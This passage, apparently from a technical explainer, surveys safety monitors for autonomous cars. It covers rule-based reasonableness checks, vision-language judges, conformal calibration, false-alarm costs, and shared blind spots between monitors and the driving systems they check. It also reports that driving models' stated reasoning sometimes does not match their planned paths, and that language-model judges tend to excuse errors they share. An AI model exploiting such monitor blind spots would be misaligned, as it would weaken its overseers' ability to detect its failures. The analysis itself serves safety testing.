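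A monitor can receive raw sensor data, the driving system's own description of the scene (a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds), the planned path, or some combination of these. These inputs largely determine which errors it can detect. In the late-braking run at the crossing, the driving system's description at first includes a van but no pedestrian. A monitor that receives only this description and the plan will accept the plan, because driving past a parked van is normal. A monitor that also receives the camera image might detect the pedestrian itself.

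In simulation, a monitor can also use the simulator's record of where everyone really is. It can compare this record with the driving system's description and report the mistake as soon as it occurs, even in a run where the car happens to stop in time.

A monitor's simplest output is a verdict of accept or flag. A score lets engineers look at the worst runs first, and a reason helps them group flagged runs by cause. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) let their monitor return both "safe" and "unsafe" when it can't rule out either. They suggest the car could respond to this answer differently from a clear "unsafe".

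### Tests before release and checks on board

A monitor for simulated tests can wait until the run is over and take minutes to judge it, and a false alarm wastes only some of an engineer's time. A monitor on board the car has to judge a plan before the car follows it, and a false alarm may make the car brake hard unnecessarily.

The onboard monitor also has to predict what other people will do. Marques and colleagues give the example of a path that passes close to a pedestrian at the kerb. The path is safe if the pedestrian waits and unsafe if they step out, and their decision may depend on how the car moves. After a closed-loop run, the monitor doesn't need this forecast because the simulator has already computed what the pedestrian did. But testers still need to judge the plans as well as the outcome, because otherwise a reckless pass counts as good driving whenever the pedestrian happens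 to wait.

Waymo uses its Critic for the first job and its onboard check for the second. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic examines millions of road miles a week, as well as tens of billions of simulated miles. It looks for unsafe or illegal driving, jerky turns and uncomfortable braking. The largest Critic models need too much computing power to examine that many miles, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their judgements. The onboard check, also AI-based, compares every path with physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Waymo gives no error rates for either component in these descriptions.

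If a car has an onboard monitor, testers should run it in simulation because it is part of the driving system. They should also record every path it blocks. Otherwise, a planner that keeps proposing paths that would cause collisions could look faultless until the onboard monitor misses one.

### Gilpin's reasonableness monitors

In *Reasonableness Monitors* (2018), Leilani Gilpin, a computer scientist then at MIT, proposed an early kind of monitor based on the idea that each part of a machine should be able to explain what the neighbouring parts are doing. If it can't, this is evidence that one of the parts, or the communication between them, has failed. The monitor needs only a part's output, so engineers can use it with a neural network they can't interpret or with a supplier's proprietary software.

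The first version judged sentences that describe a scene, such as an image-captioning network might produce. Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, uses the sentence "a mailbox crosses the street". The monitor processes it in four steps:

1. A parser finds the actor (the mailbox), the verb (crosses) and the object (the street).
2. The program translates the verb into one of a few basic physical actions, such as moving, propelling, grasping or ingesting. These come from a theory of language by Roger Schank. To choose one, the program looks up the verb in ConceptNet, a public network of common-sense facts, and counts the "is a" links between the verb and reference words such as "move", "hit" and "eat". "Cross" is closest to moving.
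3. The program looks up the actor in the same way and classifies the mailbox as an object, as opposed to a person, an animal or a vehicle.
4. It checks the constraints on the action. Anything that moves by itself has to be a person, an animal or a vehicle. The mailbox breaks this constraint, so the monitor returns "unreasonable" and gives the broken constraint as the reason.

If the sentence ends with "in a hurricane", the program changes the action from moving to propelling. Weather can propel a mailbox, so the monitor accepts the sentence.

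#### From descriptions to driving plans

*A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines* (Gilpin and Kagal, 2019) extended the method to driving plans. The monitor receives the car's previous state, its intended next state, and information about traffic lights, pedestrians and other objects in the road. The basic actions are now to move, turn, stop or yield, and the rules come from the Massachusetts driver's manual. For the thesis, Gilpin wrote a script that picked out sentences containing words such as "if" and "because" and turned them into 221 rules, then cut these to 90.

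If the car plans to keep moving at the crossing while the pedestrian is in its path, the pedestrian rule applies and the monitor rejects the plan with the explanation "Since there is a pedestrian in the road, move is unreasonable." If the light is green and the car plans to wait for the pedestrian, the monitor accepts the plan, because drivers with a green light still have to yield to people in the road.

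#### How well the monitors worked

Gilpin wrote 100 scene descriptions, half of them reasonable, and the monitor judged 82 correctly. It accepted 8 of the 50 unreasonable descriptions and rejected 10 of the 50 reasonable ones. Gilpin traced 14 of these 18 errors to ConceptNet and 4 to the parser. In one failure, the monitor accepted a hamburger crossing the street because it correctly followed ConceptNet's links from "hamburger" to "food" and from "food" to "animal", the second of which is false.

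The monitor in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems* (Gilpin, 2019) correctly judged whether driving plans were reasonable in all 24 test cases. The cases combined four traffic light states, three motions, and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The monitor's rules covered the same few conditions, so the result mainly confirms that the program applied them correctly. Gilpin expected that a working vehicle would need more complex rules and that accuracy might fall. The cases also contain no distances or times, so a plan to stop for the pedestrian counts as reasonable whether the car begins to brake after 0.5 or 0.8 seconds.

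In a separate study, 100 people recruited online rated 40 of the explanations. The average rating was 3.94 on a scale from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). These ratings are weak evidence of whether the explanations were correct, since the one about the hamburger is as clear as the others.

A more serious limitation is that a reasonable description can be false. "A van is parked by the crossing" breaks no constraint, even if the driving system has mistaken a pedestrian for part of the van. Gilpin notes a similar problem with computer-generated captions, which often describe a plausible scene that is not the one in the picture. A monitor needs a second source of information to detect such errors.

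### Conflicts between monitors

In the thesis, the second source is another part of the car. Separate monitors check the vision system, the lidar and the "tactics" subsystem, which consists of braking, steering and power. Each monitor returns a judgement and its reasons in the same symbolic form. A program called the synthesizer compares the judgements and resolves conflicts using a ranked list of priorities. Passenger safety comes first, followed by how safe the passengers feel, their comfort and route efficiency.

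Gilpin implemented only the first priority, passenger safety. Passengers count as safe if the car doesn't suddenly change speed or direction and there is no threat, meaning a large moving object close to the car.

Gilpin demonstrated the method on a simulation of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The car's software had classified the pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. In the simulation, the three monitors returned the following:

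| Monitor | Input | Judgement | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | An object whose label keeps changing | Unreasonable | Give this less weight |
| Lidar | A large moving object | Reasonable | Avoid it |
| Tactics | The car is moving fast and straight ahead, as before | Reasonable | Proceed |

The lidar and tactics monitors both accept their inputs, but the car can't follow both recommendations. The object meets the definition of a threat, so proceeding would violate the first priority. The synthesizer therefore follows the lidar monitor and recommends that the car slow down and veer. It gives the vision system's labels less weight, but still uses the camera's detection of something there.

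This demonstration shows how the reasoning works but does not test detection. The simulator, CARLA, could not show a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin set the changing labels by hand and altered the lidar data to match the bicycle's length. In the real crash, Uber's software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. However, Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, so a correct judgement from a monitor would have helped only if the car could act on it.

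Gilpin also tested the synthesizer on nuScenes, by changing the labels or sizes of about half of the objects in each frame. The task was to identify which objects were wrong:

| How the program handled conflicts | Correct | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported every error from every monitor | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always preferred one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Used the safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

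The safety priority improved both kinds of error, although Gilpin invented the mistakes and real perception errors may follow other patterns.

The priority would need changes before testers could use it at the crossing. Its definition of a threat covers only large, moving objects, so it might exclude a small child and would exclude a pedestrian who freezes in front of the car. The list also protects only the people in the car, who are in little danger from a collision with a pedestrian.

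#### Rules that drive the car

In *AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021), a program uses 35 common-sense rules to decide when a car should brake, turn or change lanes. Kothawade and colleagues say that, in theory, it never makes a wrong decision if the rules and the description of the scene are correct. But a monitor has to check for errors in both. If it used the same rules and description as the planner, it would approve every mistake the planner made. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025) builds on this work but generates the common-sense model as a separate layer to support a learned driving system.

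### Other kinds of monitor

Gilpin's monitors compare a description or plan with general knowledge. Other monitors make different comparisons and so detect different errors:

| Monitor | What it compares | Errors it can detect | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness | A description or plan with common-sense facts and road rules | Impossible scenes, illegal actions | Plausible descriptions that are false |
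| Unfamiliar input | Sensor data with the training data | New kinds of object, strange weather, camera faults | Bad driving in familiar scenes |
| Motion | The car's motion with the positions of other road users | Too little room or time | Wrong responses to signs and gestures |
| Vision-language model | An image and a path with what the model learned in training | Mistakes in unusual scenes that no rule covers | Small errors in distance and timing |
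| Reasoning and path | A path with the driving model's stated reasons | Paths that depart from the stated manoeuvre | Bad driving that fits the stated reasons |

#### Unfamiliar input

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes monitors that continuously compare new input with the training data. When the difference is too large, the car can alert a human operator or switch to a more limited way of driving. In simulated tests, the monitor can also flag a run for an engineer to review.

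One common design uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers an alarm. A tiger on the road would probably trigger it even if the car stopped perfectly. But the monitor would probably miss a car braking late for a pedestrian who appears from behind a van parked at a crossing, because vans and pedestrians are familiar.

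In simulation, an image can also look unfamiliar because the simulator drew it badly. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) used SelfOracle, an autoencoder-based monitor, on streets reconstructed from real drives. When the simulated car left the recorded route, rendering faults increased the difference between each image and the autoencoder's copy of it. This could help the monitor detect a car going off course, but the monitor would be responding to the simulator's faults and might not raise an alarm on a real road.

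#### Motion

Safe-distance rules and temporal logic can both serve as motion monitors. Yu and colleagues used a simpler monitor, which raises an alarm if any other road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. For a car at 12 m/s, this area is 24 m long and widens by up to 6 m on each side. At the crossing, the pedestrian comes into view 20 m ahead and is immediately inside the area. But the parked van is inside it too, so the alarm would sound on every approach and could not distinguish the version that stops in time from the one that doesn't.

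In simulation, a motion monitor can take exact positions from the simulator. On a real car, it usually depends on what the perception software has detected. If that software mistakes a pedestrian for part of a van, the monitor can't check the car's path against the pedestrian's position.

### Vision-language models as judges

Rules and distances are little help in judging how a car handles Koopman's example of a construction worker holding a stop sign. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, may be able to interpret such a scene without a special rule for it.

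Marques and colleagues gave two open models an image from the car's front camera with the planned path drawn on it, and asked whether the path was safe. They counted a path as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds in CARLA led to a collision. Without statistical correction, Qwen3-VL-8B flagged only 4.6% of the unsafe paths, and Cosmos-Reason2-8B flagged 39.1%. A single image doesn't show how fast anyone is moving, which probably made the task harder. Waymo also reports that vision-language models reason well about a scene as a whole but lack spatial awareness and are too slow to control the car in real time.

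#### DriveJudge

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, leave the measurements to ordinary code. Their vision-language model receives camera images and a map of the surrounding objects and lanes, and decides which of seven rules are relevant. The rules cover matters such as collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Code then calculates how well the car followed each rule and combines the results:

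*S* = Σ *g*ₘ *w*ₘ *s*ₘ / Σ *g*ₘ *w*ₘ

Here *s*ₘ is the car's score on rule *m*, from 0 to 1, *w*ₘ is the rule's usual weight, and *g*ₘ is the relevance the model gives it, also from 0 to 1. Suppose a car crosses a lane line to get around a fallen branch. It scores 1 for avoiding collisions, 1 for progress and 0.1 for lane keeping. If the three rules have equal weight, the total is 0.7. If the model sets the relevance of lane keeping to 0, the total rises to 1.

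To train and test the system, Sun and colleagues collected 33,577 two-second samples of human driving from segments that fixed rules had scored low. Human annotators considered the driving reasonable in about 85% of the samples. Fixed rules can therefore produce many false alarms in unusual situations, where a good driver may have to cross a line or stop abruptly.

Sun and colleagues measured how well each method separated reasonable from unreasonable driving in 1,083 test samples. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen reasonable drive higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, which is 50% for random guessing.

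| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1, without extra training | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4, without extra training | 48.6% |
| DriveJudge, larger version | 78.9% |

At one threshold, GPT-5.4 classified 76.7% of the samples correctly. A monitor that accepted every sample would have matched this, because 76.7% of them were reasonable, so the figure is not evidence that GPT-5.4 performed better than its AUC suggests. The comparison also favours DriveJudge, because Sun and colleagues selected the samples for their low scores under fixed rules and trained DriveJudge on other samples from the same collection.

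Because DriveJudge can switch off irrelevant rules, it could also switch off an important one by mistake. If it wrongly set the relevance of the collision rule to 0, that rule would not lower the score when the car hit a pedestrian. Testers could prevent this by always applying the collision rule and letting the model choose among the rest.

*DriveCritic* (2025) uses a vision-language model to choose the better of two paths. This is useful for comparing two versions of the driving software, but the better path may still be unacceptable. For example, if the car would hit a pedestrian whether it brakes after 0.8 seconds or not at all, the model should still choose the late brake.

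### Checking a path against its stated reasoning

Some recent driving models write a short explanation of each plan, which testers can also check. Yu and colleagues studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA. At each planning step, it outputs a sentence such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red", along with a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Yu and colleagues treated the sentence as a specification and checked whether the path met it. They collected 150 pairs of sentences and paths from simulated drives.

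Yu and colleagues first tested whether the reasoning was reliable. Human annotators checked whether its claims matched the scene, whether the proposed manoeuvre was safe and whether the reasons supported it. In 50 of the 150 pairs, the reasoning failed at least one of these checks. In 43 of those 50, it relied on a claim about the scene that was false or unsupported by the images, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. The reasoning was reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. They chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving.

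In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable reasoning, the path did not match the reasoning. For example, the car might stay in its lane after the text said to change lanes, or only slow down when the text said to stop.

#### Adding lane information

To detect mismatches automatically, Yu and colleagues gave the text and a list of the car's future positions and speeds to a separate judge model, which scored how well they matched from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raised an alarm. This worked poorly on curves, where a car that stays in its lane still moves sideways relative to its initial direction. In one case, the road bent right and the text described a nudge left around a trash bin. The path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading, which seemed to contradict the text. But relative to the centre of the lane, the car did move left as described, from 0.96 m on the right to 0.54 m on the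 left.

Yu and colleagues therefore added the car's distance from the centre of the lane to the judge's input. They measured the results with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real mismatches that raise an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect monitor and is low if either quantity is low. With lane information, the judge Claude Opus 5.5 correctly flagged 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. Its precision was 21/25 = 0.84, its recall was 21/26 ≈ 0.81, and its F1 was 0.82. All four judges improved:

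| Judge | F1 with positions and speeds only | F1 with lane information |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The small Qwen model with lane information did better than the much stronger Opus 5.5 without it, so the right input can matter more than a stronger judge. Some errors remained because the judges didn't receive the positions of other vehicles and had to guess from the car's own speed whether it was keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead.

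Alpamayo makes ten plans a second. With lane information included, Jev took about 0.1 seconds to check a plan, DeepSeek took 3.75 seconds, and Qwen took 30.5 seconds on the researchers' own hardware. A monitor for simulated tests doesn't have to keep up with the car, but its speed still affects how long testing takes. A 10-second run contains 100 plans, and Qwen would need about 51 minutes to check them one after another.

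#### Mismatches and danger

The annotators separately judged whether each path was safe. Of the 26 mismatched paths, 7 (27%) were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching paths (3%). A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, even in a simulated run that ends without a collision, though most mismatched paths were safe.

Yu and colleagues compared their monitor with SelfOracle and the two-second motion monitor on these 100 pairs, and on 15 unsafe paths from especially hazardous scenes:

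| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged, of 9 | False alarms, of 91 safe paths | Hazardous scenes: unsafe paths flagged, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and path, with lane information and Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| SelfOracle, better of two versions on the 9 unsafe paths | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Two-second motion monitor | 4 | 33 | 4 |

The reasoning monitor found more of the unsafe paths than the other two monitors in both sets, but it missed more than half of those in the hazardous scenes. The numbers are small. Yu and colleagues also describe the other two monitors as simple baselines that better safety monitors might beat.

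A path can match sound reasoning and still be unsafe, because a sentence leaves out most of the details that make a manoeuvre safe. At the crossing, the text might say "slow down for the pedestrian". Suppose the car begins to brake after half a second, but at 3 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². The text is correct, and the path matches it because the car slows down, but the car still hits the pedestrian at about 7.7 m/s.

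A path can also match bad reasoning. Yu and colleagues removed the unreliable reasoning by hand before measuring how well the monitor worked, and they have not yet automated that step. Of the 50 pairs they removed, 8 had unsafe paths. The stated reasoning may also have little to do with how a model chose its path. Earlier research they cite found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influences its driving, while the text from another driving model, ORION, does not.

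The original failure at the crossing could also pass this check. If a driving model mistakes the pedestrian for part of the van, it may write "keep lane since the road ahead is clear" and plan a path that stays in the lane. To catch the mistake, testers need a monitor that gets the pedestrian's position from the simulator or independently detects the pedestrian in the sensor data.

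## Testing whether the monitor is accurate and independent

A monitor can miss a bad action or raise a false alarm by flagging a good one. Testers measure how often it makes each error by running it on drives where they already know which actions were bad.

### Misses and false alarms on labelled runs

The right verdicts, or labels, should come from a source outside both the monitor and the driving system, such as the simulator's record of collisions or a group of human annotators. Testers then calculate two rates:

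- The miss rate is the number of bad actions the monitor accepts, divided by all bad actions.
- The false-alarm rate is the number of good actions it flags, divided by all good actions.

A monitor that can brake the car is harder to score, because its braking changes the run. An early false alarm might slow the car so much that a later crash never happens, and the monitor would get credit for preventing it. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) avoided this by recording each simulated trip without the monitor and then repeating the same driving with it. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, and any earlier alarm counted as false.

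The miss rate is hard to measure because only bad actions count towards it. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built a monitor for a pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. Their rule required the detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 m, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. That is a miss rate of 6.5%, but with only 31 failures the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 21%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, though Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. In both misses, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which is the same kind of mistake as the one with the van at the crossing.

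A driving system that fails once in 10,000 runs would produce about 100 failures in a million random runs. If the monitor missed 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from about 5% to 18%. A search method can produce failures much faster, but they may be easier or harder for the monitor to detect than the failures that occur in ordinary traffic. Testers can correct for this difference with importance sampling, provided no single run has too large a weight.

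### Conformal calibration

The two vision-language models that Marques and colleagues tested missed most unsafe paths when they simply answered "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers corrected them with conformal calibration, a method that uses labelled examples to set the alarm threshold. The tester first chooses an acceptable miss rate, *α*. In its simplest form for this task, the method then works as follows:

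1. Set aside labelled paths that played no part in training the model.
2. For each unsafe path, calculate the score *r* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of "unsafe" according to the model. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort these *n* scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Calculate *r* for each new path and raise an alarm if it is no higher than the threshold.

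With 99 unsafe examples and *α* = 0.1, *k* is 90. If the 90th score is 0.97, the monitor flags every path that the model rates as at least 3% likely to be unsafe. A new unsafe path from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90 and being flagged. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but with a poor model the threshold will also flag many safe paths. Repeating the steps for safe paths gives a second threshold, so the monitor can return both "safe" and "unsafe" for the same path.

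Marques and colleagues made two changes. They took *p* from a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, because the model's own answer left out some of what it had represented about the scene. They also let the threshold vary from scene to scene, with more weight on similar calibration images, and used a separate set of 5,606 images to correct the result. The test set contained 15,321 frames from other scenarios, of which 2,489 had unsafe paths:

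| Version | Qwen: unsafe paths flagged | Qwen: false alarms | Cosmos: unsafe paths flagged | Cosmos: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Calibrated, same thresholds for all scenes | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Calibrated, thresholds vary by scene | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The final version came close to the 90% target, but partly by flagging more safe paths as well as more unsafe ones. Letting Qwen's thresholds vary by scene raised the share of unsafe paths flagged by 12 percentage points and the share of safe paths flagged by 24 points. The calibrated Qwen monitor returned both "safe" and "unsafe" for 37.6% of frames.

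The guarantee assumes that the calibration and test cases could be shuffled together without changing any probabilities. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that their data break this assumption, because frames from one drive resemble each other and the test scenarios differ from the calibration scenarios. All 40,455 frames in the study came from 90 drives, in scenarios with hard braking, walls or pedestrians on the road. A result near 90% under these conditions is encouraging, but a corner case may look like nothing in the calibration set. The guarantee is also only an average across unsafe paths, so if pedestrians stepping out from behind vans made up 5% of those paths, the monitor could miss every one and still flag 90% overall.

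### Base rates

About 16% of the paths in the test set were unsafe. At that rate, roughly one in four of the calibrated Qwen monitor's alarms was correct. Unsafe paths are much rarer in ordinary driving. Suppose that 1 path in 10,000 is unsafe, and the monitor checks a million paths:

| | Paths | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 | 89.6% | about 90 |
| Safe | 999,900 | 51.8% | about 518,000 |

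Only about one alarm in 5,800 is correct, although the monitor is no worse than before. If *p* is now the share of paths that are unsafe, *d* the share of those that the monitor flags, and *f* its false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

At this base rate, a monitor that flags 90% of unsafe paths would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009% for half its alarms to be correct. By the rule of 3/*r*, testers would need about 33,000 safe paths without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low. False alarms would then be almost as hard to measure as misses, because they would also be rare.

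### The cost of a false alarm

In offline review, 518,000 alarms at 30 seconds each would take about 4,300 hours, so engineers would have to review the highest-scoring alarms first and stop when they ran out of time. They can also use a generator that raises the base rate of danger. A monitor may be practical on simulated runs where one path in six is unsafe, even if it would be useless on ordinary traffic.

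A car that makes ten plans a second would produce a million paths in about 28 hours of driving. At a false-alarm rate of 51.8%, the monitor would interrupt the car about five times a second. Even occasional needless braking is dangerous. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by Zoox's automated vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software because it sometimes braked too hard after wrongly anticipating a collision. NHTSA does not attribute this to a separate monitor, but a monitor with too many false alarms would create the same risk. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reported that hard braking has also injured Waymo and Zoox test drivers.

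The highest false-alarm rate worth tolerating depends on what each outcome costs. If a correct alarm saves *B* and a false one costs *C*, acting on the alarms is worthwhile as long as *f* is below

*f** = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *dB* / *C*

Using the calibrated Qwen monitor would be worthwhile only if preventing one collision justified at least 5,800 needless interventions, even if every correct alarm prevented a collision. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula of this form for robot arms that a monitor can stop and reset. Failures were common in its tests, occurring in about 14% of runs in one of the main conditions. Even so, a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs, because the benefit of stopping a failed attempt early was small compared with the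 harm of an unnecessary reset. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, but none of 15 comparisons showed that acting on their alarms was clearly better than never intervening.

A correct alarm can also come too late. At the crossing, the monitor has about 0.67 seconds, or 8 m of travel, to raise the alarm and engage the brakes. If this takes 0.8 seconds, the monitor detects the failure but does not prevent the collision.

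### Independence from the driving system

Two components fail independently if knowing that one has failed does not change the chance that the other has. Suppose the planner fails once in 10,000 cases and the monitor misses 10% of bad actions. If the two fail independently, the monitor misses a planner failure in 1 case in 100,000. If shared weaknesses, such as gaps in the same training data, raise the miss rate on the planner's own failures to 60%, this happens in 6 cases in 100,000. A tester who measured the 10% miss rate on staged failures and multiplied it by the planner's failure rate would underestimate the rate of undetected failures by a factor of six.

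Multiplying failure probabilities is attractive because it saves a lot of testing. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams. In one simplified example, a car has three sensors and brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Werling and colleagues estimate failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002 from these counts. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the combined system directly would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so assuming independence cuts the data needed by a factor of 100.

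The small sample can't confirm that assumption. If some shared cause, such as heavy spray, blinded two of the sensors in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, the real risk would be about ten times the estimate, but 90% of samples of 1,000 encounters would include no such case. Werling and colleagues therefore model common causes explicitly. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and lengthens the braking distance, so treating the two as unrelated can make the car look safer than it is. Butler and Finelli argue more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

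### Knight and Leveson's experiment

A monitor that is bought or built separately may still fail in the same situations as the driving system. Software engineers hoped that separate development would prevent shared failures in multi-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

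Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification but could not discuss it with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time.

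Even so, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so working at different universities did not prevent them. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which sometimes gives the wrong answer when the computer rounds its results. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Some parts of the problem were apparently harder than others, and people working separately made the same mistakes there.

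A second program was still very useful. On average, a program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while a randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times. Comparing the two outputs would have revealed about 98% of one program's failures. But if the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed together only about 0.4 times on average, so multiplying their failure rates would have understated the remaining risk by a factor of about 36.

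Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one fairly small problem and might not apply to others. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. The subject is topical again because language models make extra versions much cheaper to write, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

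### Shared errors in AI models

AI models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. When one model graded others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake, which often favoured models from its own company.

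Adding more judges may therefore help less than expected. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between nine language models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.6. A different type of model may not solve this either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models were often wrong in the same places. These studies used text, so their figures may not apply to driving, but they are a good reason to test a vision-language monitor against the particular driving model it will judge.

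### Monitors that lose coverage as the car improves

Dependence can also arise without any shared parts. In the study by Terrosi and colleagues, a neural network drove the car, while the monitor used ordinary code and its own lidar. They kept the monitor unchanged and paired it with five versions of the network from different stages of training. The second and fifth versions show the problem most clearly:

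| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the fifth version without the monitor crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. Training had mostly removed the kinds of crash that the monitor could prevent, so the monitor could not prevent a larger share of those that remained. Terrosi and colleagues stress that their car was immature and that the numbers do not describe real vehicles. But the experiment shows that a monitor's miss rate can change when only the driving system changes, so testers need to measure it again after every update.

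### Waymo's shared foundation model

*Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo published an account of its AI in December 2025 to show researchers how it differs from competitors' technology. The Driver, Simulator and Critic share a foundation model. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and another part, a vision-language model, handles unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

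The separate onboard check on the Driver's paths may not be fully independent. The decoder also produces signals for checking paths, and Waymo says the foundation model's structured description of objects and roads makes this validation possible. Waymo's account doesn't mention separate object detection for the check. If the foundation model described the pedestrian at the crossing as part of the van, the check might correctly find that the path avoided every object in that description and let the car continue.

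Waymo argues that sharing lets the three components improve together. A Critic needs to understand a scene about as well as the Driver does, and one built separately from scratch might be much weaker. Suppose the Driver fails in one of every 10,000 cases. If an independent Critic missed 40% of those failures and a shared one missed only 20%, despite having some of the same weaknesses as the Driver, the independent Critic would miss 4 failures per 100,000 cases and the shared one would miss 2. The Critic also has access to the outcome of a run, so it can detect a collision even if it didn't recognise the object beforehand.

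The lack of error rates in Waymo's account weakens this argument, because outsiders can't tell whether the shared Critic's miss rate is closer to 20% or 60%. Sharing could also give the Critic the same blind spots as the Simulator and Driver, so it might accept a near miss with a half-hidden pedestrian as normal driving.

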